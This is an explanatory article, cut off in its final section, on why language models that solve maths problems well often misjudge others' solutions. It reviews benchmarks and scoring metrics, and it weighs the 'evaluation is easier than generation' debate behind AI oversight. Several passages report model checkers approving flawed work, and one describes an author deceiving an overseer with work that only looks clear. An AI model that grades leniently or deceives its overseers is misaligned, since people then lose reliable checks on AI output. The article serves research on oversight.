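# Language models that solve problems well but misdiagnose other people's mistakes

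## What solving, checking and diagnosing a solution involve

Large language models are programs that generate text, and in the past few years they have become strong at mathematics and programming. In 2025, systems built on them reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Teachers may also ask a model where a pupil went wrong, and AI companies use models to grade other models' output. But a model that reliably solves a problem does not always reliably mark someone else's attempt at it. It may accept a flawed solution, blame the wrong line, or name a misunderstanding the writer never had. These errors matter most when the model serves as an overseer, responsible for catching faults in an AI system's work.

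How large the weakness looks depends a good deal on the task researchers give the model and how they score its reply. A piece of schoolwork shows why.

### One mistake, five tasks

A student has to solve 3(x + 2) = 15 and writes:

- Line 1: 3x + 2 = 15
- Line 2: 3x = 13
- Line 3: x = 13/3

*LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (Sonkar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists this mistake among 20 common algebra misconceptions taken from earlier studies of secondary-school students. A model can do at least five different things with this problem and this page of work.

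| Task | What the model must produce | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | Its own answer | x = 3 |
| Verdict | A judgement that the solution is sound or flawed | Flawed |
| Error location | The first step that goes wrong | Line 1 |
| Diagnosis | The mistake, and the misunderstanding or faulty rule behind it | The student multiplied only the first term in the bracket by 3 |
| Correction | A repaired solution | 3x + 6 = 15, so 3x = 9 and x = 3 |

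A model that has solved this problem can check the student's answer with almost no extra work. If it gets 3, it can compare that with the student's 13/3 and reject the solution without reading the steps. This shortcut doesn't work for a proof, which has no final number to compare, or for a solution that reaches the right answer by bad steps.

Locating an error does require reading the solution. Lines 2 and 3 follow from line 1, so it is debatable whether they are wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dispute by asking only for the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, closer to a competition marker's, and counts every step that rests on an error as an error. Line 1 is the first wrong step under either rule, but a checker that has to label all three lines would need to know which rule applies.

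Diagnosis goes further than checking by identifying what the student misunderstood. Suppose a second student multiplies only the 2, writes x + 6 = 15 and gets 9, and a third adds the 3 instead of multiplying, writes 3 + x + 2 = 15 and gets 10. All three students get the same verdict and the same error location, but each needs to learn something different. A checker needs the right diagnosis to write feedback that addresses the student's mistake. Sonkar and colleagues contrast a generic message, "Your solution is incorrect. Please review the steps", with one explaining that the number outside the parentheses multiplies both terms inside.

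Sometimes there is not enough evidence to diagnose a mistake. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the case of a student who answers −4 to (−2)². The student may have read the expression as −(2²), multiplied the base by the exponent, (−2) × 2, or made a careless slip. Longer reasoning by the model does not help, since it adds no information about the student. A follow-up question can help if the possible rules give different answers to it. On (−3)², the first faulty rule gives −9, the second gives −6, and the correct rule gives 9. On (−2)³, however, the first faulty rule and the correct rule both give −8, so the answer would not distinguish between them.

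In the bracket example, the written lines show what the student did, but not whether it was a slip or a habit. A second problem would help distinguish the two. If the student believes that the outside number multiplies only the first term, they should solve 4(x + 5) = 28 and get 23/4 instead of 2. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) uses this idea to test diagnosis. It gives a model one worked mistake and asks it to predict the same student's answer to a new problem, often one presented differently. A student who evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 has apparently added the two roots, so the same student should say that a walk of 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north ends 11 blocks from the start.

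A model that can correct a solution may not have understood what was wrong with it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 insert a single error of a known type into correct solutions, then tested models on four tasks. On solutions to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 judged correctly whether the solution was right 93.0% of the time and found the first wrong step 84.3% of the time. It named the type of error correctly in only 51.6% of cases, yet it corrected 88.3%. Li and colleagues marked a correction by its final answer, so a model could get credit by ignoring the flawed work and solving the problem afresh. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap between its scores for correcting errors and naming their type is still a reason not to treat a good correction as a good diagnosis.

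### The models that solve and the models that check

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built one. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model, told it to write its working before its answer, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its working grew longer.

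That experiment used outcome training, in which the model is rewarded for a correct final answer, whatever the steps. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The company's earlier report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds a second reward for following the required format, such as putting the answer in a box where a simple program can find it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards are easy to provide wherever an automatic check exists, but they don't show which step caused the success or failure. A solver who wrote 3x + 2 = 15 and then slipped again to 3x = 9 would still reach the correct answer and get the full reward. Guo and colleagues do report that the model developed habits of self-checking during training without being taught them, but it was checking its own working to reach its own answer.

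A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, so its training data needs a label for every step. These labels commonly come either from people, which is slow and expensive, or from a program that estimates them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an estimation method in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the known correct answer. If eight attempts start from 3x + 2 = 15 and only one goes back to the bracket and arrives at 3, the line scores 1/8. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right.

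A critic model is a language model prompted or trained to judge someone else's work in writing. Zheng and colleagues turned general-purpose models into critics using only a prompt, which asked for the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if there was none. Because a critic writes ordinary text, it can examine the solution at length before giving a verdict, and it can explain the error as well as locate it. The same model may be a solver in one experiment and a critic in another.

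### Scoring a checker

A checker can accept a flawed solution, which is a missed error, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. Many papers call one of these a "false positive", but which one depends on what the paper treats as positive. Pandit and colleagues call sound solutions positive, so their false positives are missed errors, whereas in a paper that treats errors as positive, false positives are false alarms.

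Let S be the share of sound solutions that a checker accepts and F the share of flawed solutions that it catches. Two summary scores are in common use:

Balanced accuracy = (S + F) / 2

Balanced F1 = 2 × S × F / (S + F)

The first is the plain average of the two shares. The second is their harmonic mean, which can never exceed twice the smaller one. (Zheng and colleagues call it simply F1. Ordinary F1 is a different quantity: it combines the share of flawed solutions that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are justified.)

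A checker that accepts 97% of sound solutions and catches 5% of flawed ones would have a balanced accuracy of (0.97 + 0.05) / 2, or 51%, and a balanced F1 of 2 × 0.97 × 0.05 / 1.02, or about 9.5%. The table compares it with three other checkers and includes the plain accuracy each would get on a batch of 100 solutions of which 90 are sound.

| Checker | Sound accepted | Flawed caught | Plain accuracy, 90 of 100 sound | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
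|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| The worked case | 97% | 5% | 87.8% | 51% | 9.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right 80% of the time on both kinds | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, ranks the useless checker highest, because most of the batch is sound and approving everything is right 90 times. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with two real judges that screened model responses for violations, which about 8% of the responses contained. The judge with the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, caught 57% of the violations, while the other caught 76%.

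The distortion reverses when most of the test items are flawed. Every solution in Li and colleagues' test set contains an error, so a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect verdict score. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, came close to doing so. When asked for the first wrong step in the GSM8K solutions, it labeled 91% of them flawed but identified the correct location of the error in only 18%.

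The two balanced scores avoid this problem, but they do not always agree. Balanced accuracy places the worked case one point above a coin toss, and balanced F1 places it forty points below. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because of how a checker's errors affect comparisons between models. If two models differ in how often they produce flawed work, the difference the checker reports is the true difference multiplied by S + F − 1. In the worked case that factor is 0.02, so a true difference of 20 points would show up as 0.4 of a point. A coin toss would show no difference. By that standard the checker and a coin toss are about equally useless, and the very low balanced F1 mainly reflects how lopsided the checker is. That is useful to know when missed errors are the worry, but it is safest to look at S and F themselves.

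When the task is to locate an error, F usually counts a flawed solution as caught only if the checker names the exact first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad problems. It accepted 97.62% of the sound solutions and located the first error in 1.27% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 49.44% and a balanced F1 of 2.50%. When scored on its verdicts on whole solutions instead, the same model caught 16.46% of the flawed ones. That rate is still poor, but it is thirteen times higher because the task is different.

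### The solving-checking gap

The solving-checking gap is how much better a model is at solving problems than at finding errors in solutions to the same or comparable problems. Researchers often calculate it from two measures that aren't directly comparable, most commonly by subtracting a balanced F1 score for error-finding from final-answer accuracy.

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) openly subtracts balanced F1 from solving accuracy. In its experiment, GPT-5 solved 97.4% of the GSM8K problems. When checking other models' solutions to those problems, it accepted 97.1% of the correct ones and located the first error in 4.8% of the incorrect ones, almost exactly as in the worked case above. Its balanced F1 was therefore 9.2%, and the reported gap is 88.2 points. Subtracting the checker's plain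 accuracy of 49.3% instead would have given a gap of 48.1 points. On the harder competition problems in the MATH collection, solving comes out 16.9 points ahead of checking with balanced F1, but 8.1 points behind with plain accuracy.

The raw figures also look wrong. GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, located 70.0% of the first errors in the same GSM8K solutions when Zheng and colleagues tested it. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggests a cause. A solution to "compute tan 315°" gave the sine and cosine the wrong signs, and GPT-4 identified that claim as the error, but it numbered the step 3, while the answer key, which counts from 0, numbers it 2. If the models were often counting from 1, many correct error locations were marked as failures. GPT-5's solving score of 30.5% on MATH is also odd, given that Guo and colleagues report 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1 on a 500-problem sample from that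 collection. The experiment therefore illustrates the arithmetic well but is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 checks solutions.

Measuring solving and checking in the same unit does not remove the problem. Pandit and colleagues compare the share of steps a model writes correctly with the share of those same steps it then marks correctly. If a model approves every step of its own work, it marks correctly exactly the steps it wrote correctly, so the two shares are equal. The model then appears to check as well as it solves, although it has done no checking.

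There are three common views of how solving and checking relate. The first is that checking is easier than solving, so a model should be able to judge work it could not have produced. The second is that they are separate skills, so progress at solving implies little about progress at finding errors. The third is that checking ability grows with solving ability, so better solvers will also be better checkers.

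## The view that checking is easier than solving

Much of the case for the view that checking is easier than solving comes from Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) writes that "evaluation is easier than generation", meaning that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. He calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains", including alignment research. His plan depends on it because he wants AI systems to do most of that research while people judge the results. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the same reason for expecting AI to take over much of alignment research.

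### Puzzles, products and peer review

Puzzles are the clearest examples. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that solving a sudoku takes a long time because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, yet checking a completed grid is trivial. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the starker example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Leike's principle is formally true for a large class of problems.

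Leike finds the same pattern in ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. A company has to judge its employees' work in much less time than the work took. He adds that buyers can't judge food supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, so the supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients that sellers claim.

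Leike's evidence on research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual share, would agree 62.5% of the time. The committees could also agree and both be wrong if they missed the same error. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

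He also argues that if the principle were false, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. That would be bad, but it doesn't make the principle true. People could also fail in the opposite way, by adopting a persuasive proposal because nobody noticed its flaw.

Leike allows some exceptions. For example, writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. He is also unsure about code that a reviewer won't run in case it is malicious, because rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. That doubt also matters for proofs, since a checker usually has nothing to run and must rely on reading the steps.

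In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike imagines one model writing a large program and a second model reporting possible bugs. A person can confirm a reported bug by looking at the lines listed in the report, which is much easier than finding the bug, but only because the second model has already done the searching. This doesn't show that models are good at finding bugs, and the gap between solving and checking depends on whether they are.

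### Comparing the abilities on one scale

Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022). They trained five language models of differing capability, all similar in design to GPT-3, mainly to summarise what a passage says about a given topic. Each model also learned to judge whether an answer contained a flaw and to write a critique pointing one out.

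The researchers call these abilities generation (G), discrimination (D) and critique (C). Discrimination is a verdict, while a critique has to name the flaw, which is closer to error location or diagnosis. To compare them, the researchers measured each by the quality of the answers it leads to:

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D** is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model. The model writes both, scores each for how likely it is to be flawed, and keeps the one with the lower score.
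- **C** is the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen with the help of critiques. The model writes both answers and a critique of each, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

This is best-of-N selection with N = 2. If D is higher than G, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. If C is higher than G, its critiques let a person tell them apart. If D is higher than C, the model can often tell that an answer is poor without being able to point out why.

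Suppose a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time, and its two attempts are independent. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so the choice between them matters only in the other 48%. If the model picks the right answer in three-quarters of those mixed pairs, D is 36% + 0.75 × 48%, or 72%, which is 12 points above G. D would be 84% if the model always chose correctly and 60% if it chose at random.

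D therefore falls below G only if the model chooses worse than chance, which is why Saunders and colleagues expected D and C to be at least as high as G. A positive gap shows that the model has some ability to tell good answers from bad, but it doesn't show that the model catches most errors. The possible gain also shrinks as the model gets better at solving. A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most 2.9 points.

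The models scored higher on D and C than on G, except on tasks they could not do at all. Whether D or C was higher depended on the task. The researchers used summarising and four other tasks with exact answers, for which a program could replace the human judge.

| Task | What a critique has to name | D compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a topic | A flaw in the summary | D higher, by about the same amount at every model size |
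| Making a logical formula true (3-SAT) | A clause that fails | D higher |
| Adding two 6-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | C higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on a passage (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | C higher |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | C higher according to the appendix; the main text doesn't list it |

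On most of the exact-answer tasks, D may lose ground to C as models grow, but on RACE the trend ran the other way.

A model's ability to point out flaws (C) can fall below its ability to tell good work from bad (D), because it may recognise poor work by signs that don't explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might identify a summary's writer from their style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be weak. It would then give a correct verdict with no flaw to report.

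C can also exceed D, partly because of how the researchers measured C. A person or program discarded invalid critiques, so a model could get credit for a correct objection even if it had little confidence in it. D had no such filter. Describing a flaw may also have served as a form of reasoning, which the yes-or-no verdict lacked.

Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found 45% of the flaws that another writer had planted when they saw eight of the model's critiques, compared with 27% without help. That supports Leike's point about reported bugs, although people still missed more than half of the flaws with the critiques.

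The sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to today's reasoning models, because the models tested learned only from examples, without reinforcement learning, and gave their verdicts without working through the answer first. At the time, Leike saw D's small lead over C on summaries as a good sign, because it suggested that models were reporting most of the flaws they could detect. But he found it worrying that the lead did not shrink in larger models.

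### Writing a program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the principle as a general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He objects that people draw it from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition quick to check. It follows only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

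Several commenters on Wentworth's post replied that this compares unlike tasks, because the writer has to produce one program of their own choosing, while the checker needs a method that works on every program. A real overseer only has to check the program in front of it, and can refuse anything unclear. One commenter gives the example of ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Another commenter would require the author to prove that the program halts, and would send back any proof that was too hard to check.

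This works well with a cooperative author. An author who wants to pass off bad work will look for a program that only seems clear to the overseer, and asking for another attempt gives them another chance to find one. The commenters also disagreed about how much an overseer has to catch. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. Defenders of the principle answer that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation useful. They add that people can easily confirm a security hole once someone has pointed it out, although confirming reported holes doesn't show that none are left.

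A further comment reverses Cook's example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Someone who is also given the primes can confirm it quickly. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends on the evidence that comes with it. A sound solution with small, explicit steps supplies that evidence, because a checker can confirm each step in turn. A flawed solution doesn't show where it goes wrong, so the checker has to search for the error.

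Others think the advantage of checking over solving varies by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good result usually takes much less work than finding one. The advantage may be small in fields like philosophy, where people have to weigh vague concepts against each other, and alignment research may lie somewhere in between. Saunders and colleagues accept that for some questions, checking an answer is no easier than finding one. For example, judging a proposed solution to climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the climate.

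In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, to this issue. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would make it workable to delegate almost anything. Commenters reasonably objected that claiming checking is easy is different from claiming it is easier than solving. Checking can be easier than solving and still be too hard for the overseer.

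### Recognising a fact before recalling it

There is good recent evidence that models can check some things before they can produce them, but it comes from factual recall and holds only under certain conditions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. During training they tested whether each model could give the answer itself, accept the right answer, and reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. Recall usually caught up with more training, though in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, it lagged throughout.

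Models are therefore better at checking a fact than recalling it only when they have had a moderate amount of exposure to it. With too little exposure they can do neither, and with enough they do both well. Davidson and colleagues found the same order in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. They used share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which have high, medium and low coverage in public sources, respectively. The models never became reliable at both recalling and checking the lottery numbers for any year.

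For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each claim separately. It will accept only the right claim about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong claim 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

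However, the raw percentages exaggerate checking's lead, because guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions and close to zero on recall. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 84% is 68% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while its recall is about 50% of the way. On this scale, checking leads by about 18 points instead of 34.

In one experiment, Davidson and colleagues found that models were worse at checking answers than at giving them. They changed a fact and trained the models only on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but when checking someone else's answer, they still accepted the old one as well as the new. The training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often leaves that out too.

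Davidson and colleagues distinguish checking facts from checking computations. Recognising a fact takes one judgement about one claim, whereas a worked solution may contain dozens of claims, each depending on earlier ones.

### What the view predicts

If checking is easier than solving, a model that reliably solves a problem should find errors in other people's solutions to it at least as reliably, so the solving-checking gap should be zero or negative. The argument for this, stated formally in one of the replies to Wentworth, is that a checker with no better method can always solve the problem itself. Its verdicts on final answers, as in the bracket problem, should therefore be about as good as its own answers.

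Even when comparing final answers is not enough, a model that has solved a problem correctly can check each step of another solution against its own. On this view, finding the error should therefore be easier than solving the problem was. Hard2Verify tests this prediction on olympiad proofs, and the benchmark REFUTE tests it on incorrect programs. A strong solver that often accepts flawed solutions to problems it can solve would be clear evidence against the view.

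## The view that solving and evaluating are separate skills

People who can write a good summary can usually recognise one, but *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposes that this isn't true of language models. It hypothesises that models learn to produce expert-looking work without having to understand it, so they can be better at producing such work than at understanding it.

The hypothesis is a comparison with people. Let g be a score for producing work on some task and u a score for understanding it. If a person and a model have the same g, the person's u should be higher by more than some margin ε:

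g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

A model could therefore fit the hypothesis even if it were better at choosing answers than at writing them, as long as people who write equally good answers were even better at choosing. So the hypothesis can hold even if Leike is right that evaluation is easier than generation. It challenges the further assumption that a model that produces expert work can judge such work as an expert would.

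### Choosing answers and answering questions

West and colleagues first compared writing with choosing on 13 collections of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and answering commonsense questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses, and paid online workers decided whether each was acceptable. The models then tried to pick the correct response from a list. Workers did the same and also rated responses that people had written. On 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. Both models did so on 7.

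The gap grew when the wrong options were harder to spot. In a test using news summaries, the easy wrong options were summaries of other articles. To make hard ones, the researchers changed up to two names or similar details in the source article and had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time against easy options and 19% of the time against hard ones, while people stayed accurate.

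In the other test, models answered questions about their own output. For example, a model might write an article to fit a given summary and then choose the summary that best matched its article. The models often answered incorrectly, even though the researchers used only text that people had approved. Human readers of the same text did better. West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would do even better on their own writing.

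GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on tasks with strict rules. It was often better at telling whether its text obeyed the rules than at obeying them. One task was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. As in the sudoku example, the rules specify exactly what to check, whereas a summary has no such list of conditions.

### Marking other models' trivia answers

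Kim and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to marking in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*. They gave four models 905 trivia questions and marked the answers themselves. Three of the models then judged the other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The top row of the table gives the share of each model's answers that were right, and the other rows give the share of each judge's verdicts that were right.

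| | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's answers | PaLM-2's answers | Vicuna-13B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 79% | 88% | 66% | 46% |
| Verdicts by GPT-3.5 | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| Verdicts by GPT-4 | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| Verdicts by PaLM-2 | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |

On average, GPT-3.5 was right in 62% of its verdicts and 79% of its own answers. GPT-4's figures were 80% and 88%. PaLM-2, a Google model, was better at judging (70%) than at answering (66%). Oh and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to Vicuna-13B, a small open model that often added new questions to its replies. The judges marked those replies inconsistently.

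These averages are hard to interpret because they are plain accuracies, and a judge that approved every answer would score roughly the figures in the top row. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 both scored below this baseline on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 scored well above it on PaLM-2's answers, so it was clearly doing some checking.

The more telling results concern questions that the judge had itself answered correctly. A judge that knows the answer should give almost perfect verdicts, but Oh and colleagues' counts work out as follows:

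| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% |

PaLM-2 accepted about five in six wrong answers to questions it had got right. This should not happen if a model can always check an answer by solving the problem itself. However, the judges had to reply with just a label, so they could not write out their own answer and compare. The result therefore shows that a model can answer a question correctly and still fail to use that answer in a verdict, but not that it would still fail if it solved the problem first.

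The judges also got verdicts right on questions they had answered wrongly. When another model gave the correct answer to such a question, GPT-3.5 accepted it 73% of the time, GPT-4 78% and PaLM-2 89%. Oh and colleagues suspect that the judges were inclined to agree. That fits PaLM-2, which accepted nearly everything. GPT-4 was much stricter, so it may have recognised answers that it couldn't recall. Davidson and colleagues compare this to remembering a name versus picking it from a list, two tasks that psychologists think rely on partly distinct mechanisms. Telling recognition from leniency would require knowing how often GPT-4 rejected wrong answers to the questions it had missed.

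### Making the comparison fairer

There are good reasons to doubt that these experiments show solving and evaluating to be separate skills. The models tested are several generations old. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, because West and colleagues' writing test accepted any acceptable response as correct, while the choosing test accepted only one option. Experimenters can also lower scores on a choosing test by writing more convincing wrong options.

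West and colleagues' human baseline weakens the last two objections, because people were given the same options and did well. But GPT-4 wrote the hard options, and it may have been unusually likely to choose its own wording.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, removed both problems and made much the same comparison as Saunders and colleagues did with D and G. A model wrote several answers and picked the one it judged best, and the researchers compared that answer's score with the score of one picked at random. Both scores came from the same answers and marking scheme, and the researchers planted no wrong options.

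In 54 of 56 experiments, the answer a model chose from among its own was not reliably better than one picked at random. On grade-school maths problems, choosing raised LLaMA-3 70B's accuracy only from 77.7% to 78.8%. On trivia, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The experiments could have missed small gains, and choosing can't help much when a model's answers are mostly alike. Even so, these results are a problem for the view that checking is easier than solving, which implies a clear gain wherever a model's answers vary in quality.

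Saunders and colleagues did find such gains, but they had trained their models to judge flaws, whereas Jiang and colleagues prompted theirs with a few examples, so judging may need separate training. Jiang and colleagues also report that their pattern did not appear in the FLAN models, which had a different initial training objective.

Their models are also old. The best reply to that objection is *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which found that even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 accepted some solutions that reached the correct answer through bad reasoning. People, by contrast, were only slightly worse at marking such solutions than at solving the problems.

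### Why people are harder on other people's arguments

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber give a well-known explanation of why people might judge arguments better than they produce them. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and for deciding whether to be persuaded. A speaker trying to persuade someone has little use for reasons against their own side. Listeners need "epistemic vigilance" (care about whom and what to believe) because accepting a bad argument may leave them misinformed. The theory therefore predicts bias when people produce arguments, but not when they evaluate them to learn something.

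People also have reason to be lazy about their own arguments. Mercier points out in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that anticipating every objection takes a lot of effort, and it is easier to wait and see which ones the other person raises.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this by having people judge their own arguments without realising it. Participants solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else. For one problem, the argument was really their own, and the experimenters told them they had originally given a different answer.

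About half the participants said they had noticed the switch. The others rejected their own argument 56% of the time in one experiment and 58% in a second. They were also more likely to reject it when it was wrong:

| | Arguments for wrong answers rejected | Arguments for right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 66% | 41% |
| Experiment 2 | 69% | 43% |

These people could tell good arguments from bad, but not very well. Scored as checkers, they would have a balanced accuracy of 62% in the first experiment and 63% in the second. These figures leave out everyone who noticed the switch, and those people were more likely to have solved the problem correctly.

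People are less vigilant when they already agree with a conclusion. In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with almost identical methods and opposite results. Each group thought the study that contradicted its view was much worse. Mercier and Sperber argue that these participants were really producing arguments for their own side. That may be right, but it makes their theory harder to test, because any biased evaluation could be reclassified as production.

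The evolutionary story is also disputed. In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), Dogramaci objects that the story depends on the claim that getting other people to believe whatever you already believe is an advantage, and argues that this claim is false. But even if the story is wrong, people could still be harder on others' arguments than on their own.

### What outcome training rewards

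If people judge carefully because being misled costs them something, models may judge badly because it costs them nothing in training. Applied to reasoning models, the argument goes like this:

1. Because outcome training rewards only the final answer, a bad step that doesn't spoil the answer goes unpunished, and training may even reinforce it.
2. The model gets no reward for rejecting someone else's flawed solution and no penalty for accepting one.
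3. When the model later has to mark a solution, it tends to do what training has strengthened. It works out the answer and looks for a match, without examining each step.

This is still a hypothesis. Sun and colleagues favour it as an explanation of their results, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. West and colleagues had proposed an earlier version, in which training a model to reproduce text encourages understanding only where it helps the model do so. They also suggested a commercial reason: developers may have put more effort into models that produce work because people find producing it harder than understanding it.

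*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the company that used outcome training to build R1, offers some support for this view. It says that rewarding final answers "does not naturally develop the models' ability to verify proof validity" and that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained checker easily found flaws. These observations are useful, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

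In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One copy learned to solve maths problems and was rewarded for correct final answers. The other learned to judge its own solutions and was rewarded for correct verdicts. Both copies then judged solutions that a different model had written.

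| Model size | Verdicts right before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The results for the two smaller models fit the hypothesis well. Training to solve barely changed one model's judging accuracy and lowered the other's, while training to judge improved both. The largest model is an exception, because training to solve improved its judging almost as much as training to judge did.

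The skills were also less separate in the other direction. The copies trained only to judge solutions were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, with average scores of 38.4% and 38.9% for the largest model. This may be because Chen and colleagues counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct, so a model could earn the reward for judging by working out the answer itself. Since only the final answer counted, the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of training helps a model find a bad step.

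## The view that error-finding grows with solving ability

The third view is that solving and checking draw on the same underlying ability, so a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at finding other people's errors. A model could always be worse at checking than at solving and still fit this view, as long as the two improved together.

The best argument for this view is that a checker needs some of the same knowledge as a solver. For example, both need the rule for expanding brackets, which tells a checker that 3(x + 2) is not 3x + 2. On a longer problem, the checker also needs some idea of how a sound solution would go. Zheng and colleagues saw this in their human annotators when they built ProcessBench. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors, yet they hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves.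 This hurt the speed and quality of their work, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

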